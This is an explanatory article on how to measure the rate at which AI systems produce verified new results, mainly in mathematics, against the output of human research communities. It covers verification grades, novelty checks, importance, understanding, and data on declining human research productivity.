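# Measuring how fast AI systems make discoveries, compared with human research communities

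## What discovery throughput is

Discovery throughput is the number of verified new results of a given kind that a researcher, a research community or an AI system produces per unit of time. Examples are twelve proofs of open problems a year and one new class of antibiotic a decade. A result is verified if someone has checked that it is correct by a method the field accepts, such as replication, expert review or a computer-checked proof. The throughput ratio is the AI systems' throughput divided by the human community's throughput, for the same kind of result over the same length of time. At a ratio of 0.1, AI systems produce one result for every ten that people produce, and above 1 they produce more than people do.

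"Discovery" here means any advance in public knowledge, including inventions and more efficient algorithms. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, uses the word in this broad sense in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 survey of public data.

The question of how fast AI systems make discoveries is recent. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel could still ask why models with "basically every known fact about the world memorized" had apparently not made a single discovery. *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post about an earlier wording of his question, mentions that Patel had received no good answers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem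 in mathematics, and credited the work jointly to the company's model Claude.

### Models, agents, open problems and Lean

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Developers train it further to follow instructions and work through problems, so it can answer a question, write software or draft a proof. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools such as code and search. It runs a calculation, reads the output, looks something up and tries again. *Kosmos* (2025) describes an agent system that works on one dataset for up to 12 hours, cycling through analysis, literature search and new hypotheses. The term "agent" has no exact boundary, and *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) places assistants that respond to requests and agents that pursue longer tasks on one continuum of autonomy.

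An open problem is a question that specialists have posed and that, as far as they know, nobody has answered. Lists of open problems may be out of date, so a question marked open may already have an answer. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, discusses a project that screened 700 conjectures marked open in a database of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The project reported 13 successes, which included both new solutions and answers that were already in the literature.

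Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Formalizing a proof means writing out the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument. A checking program then accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this far more stringent than asking a second language model whether an argument looks convincing.

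The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero, and those points govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how volunteers checked it within a day:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
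2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, some of them by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

A field needs people to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

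### What a rate leaves out

Throughput is a rate, but people easily confuse it with a stock, the total accumulated by a given date. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems, all released on one day. These totals are stocks. Calculating a rate requires knowing how long the model worked to produce the results, so multiplying the 372 problems by 365 to get about 136,000 a year would be meaningless.

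Throughput also does not measure importance, since a plain count of solutions gives a conjecture that was open for decades the same weight as a question a few months old. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviews papers that made substantive use of AI and finds 717 records of named open problems in them, not all of them solved. Of the 329 records that give a year of origin, 68 concern problems posed before 1990 and 36 concern problems posed in 2026.

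A discovery can be significant without being useful. One result in OpenAI's batch rules out zeros of the zeta function in a quarter of the region where they could still have been. Leech and colleagues rate its significance as unprecedented if the proof is correct, but they rate its practical value as nil because the algorithms it would improve are already fast.

Weighting results by importance is difficult because most of science has no agreed scale for it. *How much has discovery accelerated?* points out that physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge one another's work qualitatively, and that the problems with a single numerical measure are usually those where results are easy to validate. Measured throughput therefore favours fields where results are easy to check, which may well be the fields where AI does best.

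### Success rate and cost per result

Two further quantities describe how a throughput was achieved. The first is the success rate, which is the number of results obtained divided by the number of problems attempted. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a team of mathematicians who tried AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic scorer ranks them, on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Counting only the improvements as successes, its success rate was 34%. Outsiders could not have calculated this rate if the team had published only the 23 improvements.

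Cost per result is the total spending on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of results. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a test on 68 open Erdős problems, each attempt had a budget of $300 and about 3% succeeded, so a solution cost roughly $10,000. Published figures often use a different measure. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which tried an agent on 33 problems, most of them from researchers at ETH Zurich, gives the cost per attempted problem, about $213. *h1* (2026), on a theorem-proving system, reports cost conditional on success. All 16 of its runs on one Erdős problem ended in errors, so this cost is undefined for that problem, although the runs presumably cost money.

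Counting failed attempts can greatly raise the cost per result. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing behind each result in OpenAI's batch cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, but OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get 372 results. If the failures used as much computing per problem as the successes, the cost per result was nearly eleven times as high, or about $1,000 to $11,000. The top of that range is close to the *FrontierMath Erdős* figure.

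### Throughput as a product

It helps to break throughput into four factors:

*verified new results per year = attempts per year × share that succeed × share that pass checking × share that are new*

Each share is a fraction of what passed the previous step. An attempt succeeds if it produces a claimed result. The claim passes if someone verifies it (fields accept different levels of verification), and it is new if nobody had established it before.

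Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI systems in some field make 1,000 attempts in one year and 10,000 in the next.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that succeed | 20% | 10% |
| Claimed results | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share that pass checking | 80% | 40% |
| Verified results | 160 | 400 |
| Share that are new | 75% | 60% |
| **Verified new results** | **120** | **240** |

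Attempts grow tenfold, but throughput only doubles. A count of claimed results would show a fivefold rise. If the field's human researchers produce a steady 600 results of the same kind a year, the throughput ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If each attempt costs $300 throughout, the cost per result rises from $2,500 to $12,500.

The numbers are made up, but there are reasons to expect the shares to fall as attempts multiply. People tend to try the promising problems first. When attempts take little effort, people are also tempted to submit claims they have hardly read. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI across the research process, concludes that current systems are better at producing research-like output than at verifying it. It also cites an experiment in which AI-generated ideas lost more of their apparent quality than human ideas did once somebody carried them out.

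In the second year, 600 claims go unverified at the checking step. Some are wrong, but others may only be waiting, because referees who had 200 claims to read now have 1,000. Faster checking would verify only the correct claims among those waiting, so forecasters need to know what share of the 600 they make up.

Novelty can fail even when the work is good. *Kosmos* highlights seven discoveries by its agent system, three of which reproduced findings from manuscripts that the system had not seen while running. That is decent evidence of ability, but only the other four added to what people knew. (The seven are a selection, so four in seven is not the share for everything the system produced.)

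OpenAI's October batch lacks some of the numbers the formula needs. The model made about 4,000 attempts and claimed at least some advance on 372 problems, a success rate of about 9%, or about 6% if only claimed full solutions count. The share that would pass checking was unknown in the first days. Three proofs had already been removed and 14 others had needed repairs. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI had formalized 300 results across 719 manuscripts in Lean. Leech and colleagues add that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A yearly rate can't be calculated without knowing the period over which the model made its attempts.

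### Why the comparison is with a community

Comparing an AI system with one good scientist would be simpler but would mean little, because a developer can run one copy of a model or ten thousand, and the ratio of their outputs would depend mostly on the computing budget. A scientist's output also depends on other people. Colleagues pose many of the problems, referees catch mistakes, and nearly every argument relies on someone else's theorem or data. A community's output depends on its size too, so economists measure research productivity, which is progress divided by effort, as well as the raw rate of progress.

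Choosing problems is the part of this work that people most often do for the AI in current measurements. *FrontierMath Erdős* states that it measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. Its problems came from Erdős, and people picked 68 of them for interest and difficulty. The *ProofCouncil* team wrote to every member of a mathematics department to ask for questions. A throughput figure from such a test describes a system working on problems that people chose, and the same rate may not hold for a system that has to choose its own.

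Research communities also check results, and they do it well partly because their members make different mistakes. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) includes a simple mathematical model of this. In the model, wider use of AI increases the number of studies, which helps independent errors average out. But it also makes errors more alike across studies, and more studies don't average out an error they all share. In the model, a mix of people and AI therefore does better than full automation. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that AI use makes errors more alike. Still, it gives a good reason not to treat a thousand results from one AI model as equivalent to a thousand results from many laboratories.

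Another consideration is whether others can build on a result. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) distinguishes verified findings from understood ones, which members of the community can explain, defend and contest. It treats a finding as only potential progress until they can. By that standard, the Riemann proof was verified within a day but was still far from understood in late November, when Williams judged it too long and too rough for anyone to say whether its ideas would carry over to other areas. Requiring understanding is reasonable for human science, but AI systems can build on results that no person has understood, which can let both work and errors accumulate quickly. In OpenAI's batch, the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers relies on two of the other new results, both unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

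### Automation and assistance

AI can raise a field's throughput by finding results more or less alone, which is automation, or by helping people find them faster, which is assistance. Work on the Riemann hypothesis includes an example close to each. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member told Claude to take a real stab at the problem. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a longstanding bound on how many of the zeros obey it. According to METR's survey, the staff member was not a mathematician and left the mathematical choices to the model. The full proof in November was closer to assistance. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relays Alpöge's account of steering the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, with Claude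 supplying a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Even the August case was not purely automatic. METR warns in its survey that a generic prompt can hide the expertise used to choose the problem, train the model and verify the answer.

A count of everything a field discovers in a year includes results from people, from AI systems and from the two together, and often can't separate them because nobody has recorded who did what. Such a count can still measure how fast knowledge is growing, but a ratio of AI to human throughput depends on how assisted results are counted. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI, includes 110 recently solved ones. The solution materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics for 55 of them, disclose AI assistance with a solution attributed to people for 36, and disclose no AI involvement for 19. Counting the assisted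 results as human gives a ratio of 55 to 55, or 1. Counting them as AI results gives 91 to 19, or nearly 5. The 110 problems are a test set, so neither ratio describes mathematics as a whole, but the size of the difference is reason enough to report assisted results separately.

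## Deciding what counts as a verified new result

Before anyone can attribute a field's results to people or AI systems, they have to check that each claim is correct, answers the question as posed and is new. A claim that fails any of these checks shouldn't count towards throughput. It is also worth recording whether a result matters and whether anyone understands it, though people disagree much more about how to do so.

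Announcements of AI results often leave out how many claims failed. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures for the project that screened 700 Erdős conjectures. In December 2025 the researchers ran Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini model, on every problem then marked open on mathematician Thomas Bloom's website. Aletheia's automatic checker filtered the answers, and mathematicians graded the ones that passed.

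| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the automatic checker passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 4 |

An announcement could have used any of the last four numbers. Even the 4 needs a caveat, because two of those answers settle only one part of a multi-part problem. The project may also have missed some correct answers, since people never graded the 488 answers that the checker rejected.

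### Correctness

In mathematics, the strictest check is a formal proof in Lean. Once the code is written, checking it is fast and doesn't depend on the author's reputation. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that volunteers checked the Riemann proof in a day, whereas a major proof usually takes months to check. Writing the code takes most of the effort. Only a tiny proportion of research mathematics exists in Lean, so a system that works entirely in Lean can't use most known theorems until someone formalizes them.

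Experts can review any argument written in ordinary language, but their time is scarce and they can disagree. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's first answer to Erdős Problem 1051 accepted it. The fifth thought one important step, which the model had justified by appeal to "standard comparison theorems", was not rigorous enough. The graders still disagreed after an internal debate, so the team published the answer from a different run.

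AI has also made review harder to get. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge in which AI users had a week to prove ten results that the organizers had proved but not yet published. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that contestants without the relevant expertise submitted proofs they couldn't judge, which left the organizers to check every submission. Bloom similarly complains in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) about papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system has written and checked and that no human will ever read.

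A second AI system can do a first round of review, but its approval is weak evidence by itself. Of the 200 gradable answers that Aletheia's checker passed, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Checkers have presumably improved since December 2025, but anyone who relies on one should publish its error rate on a sample that people have graded.

The natural sciences have no equivalent of Lean. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, explain that scientists have no agreed set of axioms from which a program could derive a result, and that even quantum mechanics and gravity are inconsistent with each other. Scientists usually check a result by having another group repeat the experiment. Replication is generally slower than checking a proof because it uses laboratory time and materials, and a failed attempt may only mean that the second group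 did something differently. Without replication, errors can last a long time. The astronomer Walter Sydney Adams claimed in 1924 to have confirmed a prediction of general relativity, but both the measurements and the assumptions were flawed, and decades passed before new experiments corrected the mistake.

Verification therefore comes in grades:

| Grade | What people have done | What could still be wrong |
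|---|---|---|
| Announced | The finder has published a claim | Anything |
| Self-checked | The finder's own staff or model has checked it | Mistakes that finder and checker share |
| Formal proof, statement unchecked | A proof checker has accepted the proof | The proof may be of a different statement |
| Formal proof, statement checked | Someone independent has also compared the formal statement with the problem | A subtle mismatch that the reader missed |
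| Independent review | Experts with no stake in the claim have read the argument | A gap in a long or unfamiliar argument |
| Replication | Another laboratory has repeated the experiment | A flaw common to both experiments |

The last three grades are hard to rank because they apply to different kinds of work and catch different mistakes. A throughput ratio should use comparable grades for AI and human results. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs by human mathematicians are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. Requiring Lean proofs from AI systems but only journal acceptance from people would therefore make the ratio too low. Comparing announced AI results with refereed human papers would make it too high.

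### The question as posed

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so it can accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The original problem is usually stated in ordinary language, and its meaning depends on what the person who posed it had in mind, which Lean can't check.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone formalizing it in the proof checker Lean types "every even prime above 2" by mistake. There are no even primes above 2, so any statement about all of them is true. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, and the proof would be correct, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

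Mismatches like this removed 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers. Most came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. Nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's website, so it often used another valid reading, which made many of the problems trivial. In other cases the website or Erdős had made a mistake. Problem 75 asks whether a certain kind of infinite graph exists. Aletheia solved the problem as listed, and the listing matched a 1995 paper by Erdős. Outside experts then explained that Erdős had misstated the question there.

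The remedy is to have a specialist compare the statement that was solved with the one that was intended. This can take longer than checking the proof. Feng and colleagues found that the slowest part of their project was working out whether each solution addressed the intended problem and whether it was already in the literature. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website that collects AI attempts at open problems, has a "technicality" review label for answers that fit the wording but miss the intended problem.

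Specialists can also be too strict. If they reconsider what a problem meant only after an AI system has solved it, they tend to reject some solutions they would have accepted from a colleague. Settling the problem's wording before attempts begin avoids most of this.

### Novelty

The best-known mistake about novelty began with a useful literature search. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's website and thought Problem 339 looked too easy to be open. According to Scientific American, Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which gave a reference to a published solution. The problem comes from a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, so searching by hand would have been very slow. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used GPT-5 to search for solutions to the other problems listed as open and found nine more.

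eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Sellke described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, put it more strongly, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) describes what followed. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom didn't know about, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom was unaware of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied, "This is embarrassing." The post then disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologized.

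A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) described the ten finds as literature search. Some had been well hidden. The solution to Problem 1043 was a side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the argument behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The search saved mathematicians a lot of work, but none of the ten solutions was new. GPT-5 did contribute a new idea to another problem, 848, and people then settled the problem by combining that idea with suggestions from commenters on the website.

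Others soon made the same mistake. On 25 December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Problem 333. Within hours, someone else pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. A similar dispute arose outside mathematics over whether the materials reported by A-Lab, an automated laboratory, were new.

A model can also reproduce a known proof without naming its source. Bubeck and colleagues include an account by two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes. After several wrong arguments, it gave them an elegant proof of a lower bound. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier. When asked about the problem in a new session, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper.

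One easy test is therefore to ask a fresh session of a model to look for earlier work. Mathematicians have started posting failed searches on Bloom's website, and Bubeck and colleagues call these a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. But a failed search is limited evidence. As many as nine of Aletheia's answers once seemed new, and the count fell to four as people found earlier work. None of the dropped answers had been found mathematically wrong, so a Lean proof wouldn't have kept them in the count.

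The human baseline needs the same check. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's website changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier, so fewer than 111 were new human solutions from those twenty months.

### Tao's classification

The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki page to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It sorts them by the role AI played, so that finding an old paper is separate from producing a new proof, and by outcome, such as a full or partial solution. In February 2026, Scientific American used the list to report that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October. Most of that help was literature search. At about the same time, Feng and colleagues credited AI systems working alone with only eight new full solutions and two partial ones, and judged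 that many of these resembled earlier human work.

In a post from January 2026, Tao described four kinds of solution, from the most AI involvement to the least:

| AI's role | Typical result |
|---|---|
| AI works alone | A short solution that mostly follows a standard technique |
| AI modifies an existing solution | A partial solution becomes a full one, or a bound improves |
| AI supplies key calculations or steps to people | A moderately complicated and novel solution |
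| AI helps with code, references or pictures | A difficult research paper, mostly by people |

At that time, the harder or more original solutions involved less AI. That pattern had broken by May 2026, when an OpenAI model used methods from a distant branch of mathematics to disprove Erdős's 1946 conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. The role categories are still useful, but they are not a reliable guide to how difficult a result is.

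Tao's announcement about Problem 728 is a good model for wording a claim because readers can see from it what AI did, which question it answered and how far the novelty search had gone. He wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after feedback on a first attempt, and that the solution was in the spirit of the problem as the website's community had reconstructed it. To the best of his knowledge, the result was not in the literature, although similar results with similar proofs were.

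### Importance

Experts can judge importance in advance, by choosing which problems to include in a test, as Bloom did with the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They can also judge a finished result. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended accepting the unit-distance disproof "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it to a leading journal. By contrast, the experts on the Gemini project thought none of Aletheia's four new answers amounted to a research paper and some were at the level of student exercises.

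Expert judgement is quick and can take account of originality. But each expert knows a small area, so grading a batch like OpenAI's 372 results takes many people, whose standards may differ. The age of a problem is a poor substitute for expert judgement, since a problem may have been open for fifty years because nobody tried it. The Decoder reports that Tao warns on the wiki page that many of the easier Erdős problems have never had serious attention.

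Citations are easy to count in any field, but they take years to accumulate, and mistaken papers can attract many of them. Cornelio and colleagues mention chemistry papers that were widely cited before being retracted because the reported catalysts depended on miscalculated amounts of reagents. Citations also miss most minor results, since solutions to the more obscure Erdős problems rarely reach a journal and later papers rarely cite them. The lack of citations may fairly reflect how important these results are, but it makes citations useless for comparing them with each other.

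Later use is probably the best evidence. Within days of the unit-distance result, mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems. Four of them, including Bloom, disproved a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. But later use takes time to appear, and relying on it undervalues results that end a line of work. OpenAI's October batch included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of certain functions related to the zeta function, do not exist. If they had existed, mathematicians could have proved that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. The new proof rules out that approach, which matters to number theorists but wouldn't count as a use of the result.

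The same batch also contains a stronger theorem that implies the one about Landau–Siegel zeros. Counting them as two separate discoveries would count the weaker result twice, although its direct proof may still be worth having for its method.

None of these measures is good enough to support a precise weighting. It seems better to sort results into a few broad bands, using a rule written before anyone sees the results, and to report the throughput for each band.

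### Understanding

Some mathematicians think that counting theorems misses the purpose of their subject. William Thurston, a Fields medalist, wrote, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with that quotation and gives an example from Bessis's own research. One of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework in which to express it. Bessis never submitted the paper to a journal, but other researchers have cited it dozens of times, and its definitions appear in a 700-page book. He got far more recognition for solving a known conjecture with the help of one of those definitions.

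If Bessis is right, a count of theorems leaves out some of mathematicians' most valuable work. It may also exaggerate AI's share of the field, at least while AI systems mostly answer questions in terms that people have already defined.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, from October 2026, proposes tracking verified and understood findings separately, with four rules for the gap between them:

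- Authors who report an AI-found result state whether any person can explain why it holds.
- Authors who rely on a finding that nobody understands say so.
- Funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and institutions give credit for it.
- That work starts with findings that many others depend on, or whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse. Findings that bear on what science should pursue also have priority.

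The size of the gap would then indicate how much a field depends on AI. Testing for understanding takes more work than running a proof checker, because it means questioning people, for example in talks and replies to reviewers. Such a test can also go wrong, since someone may follow every line of a proof and still not see why the theorem is true.

The gap can close quickly. After OpenAI released its Landau–Siegel proof in early October, mathematicians began posting simpler versions. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported on 5 November that Barreto had shortened the proof to three pages. AI is also helping to close the gap. Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, obtained an earlier simplification through conversations with OpenAI's Astra model and claimed no human originality for it.

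The Riemann proof is at a much earlier stage. Alpöge released it without a paper explaining the argument. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first put the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages, then admitted this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000, most of it probably unnecessary. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

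There is a good case for the opposing view, that a correct new result is progress whether or not anyone understands it. Mathematicians had proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and these now hold without the assumption. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works. De Toffoli and Duede, however, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. This seems too strict as a rule for counting results, because it would leave the Riemann hypothesis on the list of open problems when its truth is no longer in doubt.

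Understanding matters more when people want to act on a result. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) imagines an AI system that designs a new kind of fusion power plant. The system might prove that the design is safe, but the proof would apply only to a mathematical model of the plant, and someone would have to judge how well the model fits the real plant.

The sensible way to measure discovery throughput is to record two dates for each result, when it was verified and when somebody could first explain it. The verification dates show how fast AI systems add to what is known, and the explanation dates show how fast people are absorbing it.

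### From an announced number to a countable one

An evaluator who starts from an announced total can work through these steps:

1. Find out what the total counts. Combine papers on the same problem, and mark any result that follows from another in the batch.
2. Record how many problems the AI system attempted and over what period.
3. Give each claim a grade of verification and set a minimum for counting. Keep claims that are waiting for a check separate from those that have failed one.
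4. Ask an independent specialist whether each result answers the intended question, and list partial solutions separately.
5. Search for earlier solutions with a fresh model session and with a specialist's help. Record the date of the search, and count literature finds under their own heading.
6. Record whether AI worked alone, worked with people or had a secondary role.
7. Sort the results into bands of importance by a rule fixed in advance.
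8. Note whether anyone can explain each result, and since when.
9. Apply the same steps to the human results in the comparison.
10. Repeat the checks after a few months and publish the corrected figures. Feng and colleagues had to revise theirs downwards even after their paper was public.

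## Measuring human research effort and its falling yield

Human output is the denominator of the throughput ratio, and the rate of progress per researcher is not fixed. In most fields that economists have measured, a researcher today contributes far less to progress than one did fifty years ago. Progress has continued mainly because there are many more researchers. A human baseline therefore needs a measure of effort as well as a count of results.

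### The idea production equation

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the best-known measurement of this kind. They split progress into two factors:

*growth rate = research productivity × research effort*

The growth rate is the percentage by which something improves each year, such as the yield of corn or the density of computer chips. For a whole economy, it is the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Research effort is R&D spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort.

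Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on research when a skilled worker earns $100,000. Dividing spending by the wage gives an effort of 500 researchers. Ten years later it spends $120 million and the wage is $150,000, so its effort is 800. If its product improved by 4% a year at both dates, research productivity fell from 0.008 to 0.005 percentage points per researcher, or by 37.5%. Dividing by the wage rather than by consumer prices avoids counting a pay rise as extra research.

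Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant. Under that assumption, five times as many researchers would make the economy grow five times as fast. *Draft for comment*, an essay by Jason Crawford on the history of these models, describes evidence against this assumption that the economist Charles Jones presented in 1995. The number of scientists and engineers in R&D in the United States rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, but the growth rate of income per person did not rise nearly fivefold.

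The equation defines one idea as an improvement of a fixed percentage, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. Discovery throughput counts results instead, and the two measures can move in opposite directions.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is steady growth of around 35% a year, and it lasted for nearly half a century.

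To measure semiconductor research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the R&D spending of more than 35 semiconductor companies and divided the total by the wage of skilled workers. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they multiplied R&D spending by the share of the company's patents that concerned semiconductors. Effort in 2014 was more than 18 times its level in the early 1970s.

Since growth stayed the same while effort rose 18-fold, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold. If one unit of effort produced growth of 35% a year in 1971, the same unit produced less than 2% in 2014. The average decline was 6.8% a year, which halves research productivity every ten years.

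### Crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

The same calculation gives a decline almost everywhere. These rates come from the 2017 working paper version of the study:

| Field | Measure of progress | Period | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Corn | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −6.2% or −9.9% |
| Soybeans | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −4.4% or −7.3% |
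| Wheat | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −3.3% or −6.1% |
| Cotton | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | +1.3% or −3.4% |
| New drugs | New compounds approved in the US | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| All cancers | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | −0.6% or −5.7% |
| Breast cancer | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | −6.1% or −10.1% |
| Heart disease | Years of life saved | 1968–2011 | −3.7% or −7.2% |
| Listed US firms | Sales, market value, employment or sales per worker | Three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% |
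| US economy | Total factor productivity | 1930–2015 | −5.3% |

Where a row has two rates, the authors measured effort in two ways. For crops, they used a narrower and a broader definition of the relevant research. For diseases, they counted either all scientific publications or only those about clinical trials. For cancer as a whole, research productivity barely fell by one measure and halved every 12 years by the other.

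Within the medical figures, research productivity for cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell. In 1985, each publication about a clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, that figure had fallen to just over one.

The evidence from firms is broad but less direct, because a company's sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research. Of the 469 firms tracked for three decades, only about 12% had rising research productivity when progress was measured by sales.

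Research productivity has fallen across the US economy as a whole, as well as in these individual cases. The cases alone could not show this, because new technologies could have replaced those that ran out of improvements, as electric power followed steam. Since the 1930s, US research effort has risen by a factor of 23 and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, and less than a factor of two comes from slower growth.

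### What a doubling of effort buys

Suppose AI doubles research effort once, by letting each researcher do the work of two. How much of the decline would that offset? The calculation is:

*years offset = ln(multiple of effort) ÷ yearly rate of decline*

Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the US economy falls by 5.3% a year in their summary table and 5.1% elsewhere in the paper. Doubling research effort therefore offsets 13 or 14 years of decline, and increasing it tenfold offsets about 44. For computer chips, doubling offsets only ten years.

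These figures depend somewhat on the wage used to calculate effort. As more people attend college, the average graduate may become less talented, so graduate earnings may understate how fast pay has risen for equally able researchers. As a rough correction, the study's online appendix adds 1% a year to wage growth, which cuts the decline to 4.1% a year. A doubling then offsets about 17 years of decline.

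The calculation also assumes that the extra effort arrives gradually, just fast enough to keep growth steady. If it arrives all at once, growth doubles and people use up ideas faster. Bloom and colleagues discuss a model in which research productivity depends on how much progress people have already made, not on the date. In that model, if effort stays constant after the jump:

*years until growth returns to its old rate = (1 − 1 ÷ multiple of effort) ÷ yearly rate of decline before the jump*

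If research effort suddenly doubles and then stays level, growth returns to its old rate in nine or ten years. The economy still gets the same 13 or 14 years' worth of progress, but sooner. After a sudden hundredfold increase, growth would return to its old rate in under 20 years, and the economy would by then have made about 90 years' worth of progress. If effort instead kept doubling about every 13 years after the jump, as it has had to do to sustain growth, growth would fall gradually towards its old rate but not below it.

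### Why the yield falls

The simplest explanation for the falling yield is that people find the easier ideas first. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares scientists to foragers who strip the ground around their camp. The first forager gathers food for all twelve hours of daylight. A later one walks for six hours to reach ground that is only half stripped, gathers for the other six, and brings back a quarter as much.

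Crawford's essay describes a more mathematical version, in which research is a random search and an invention has value only if it beats the best so far. If every attempt is an independent draw from the same pool, the hundredth has a 1 in 100 chance of setting a record and the thousandth a 1 in 1,000 chance. Drug companies face a similar problem because a new medicine has to compete with all the good ones doctors already prescribe.

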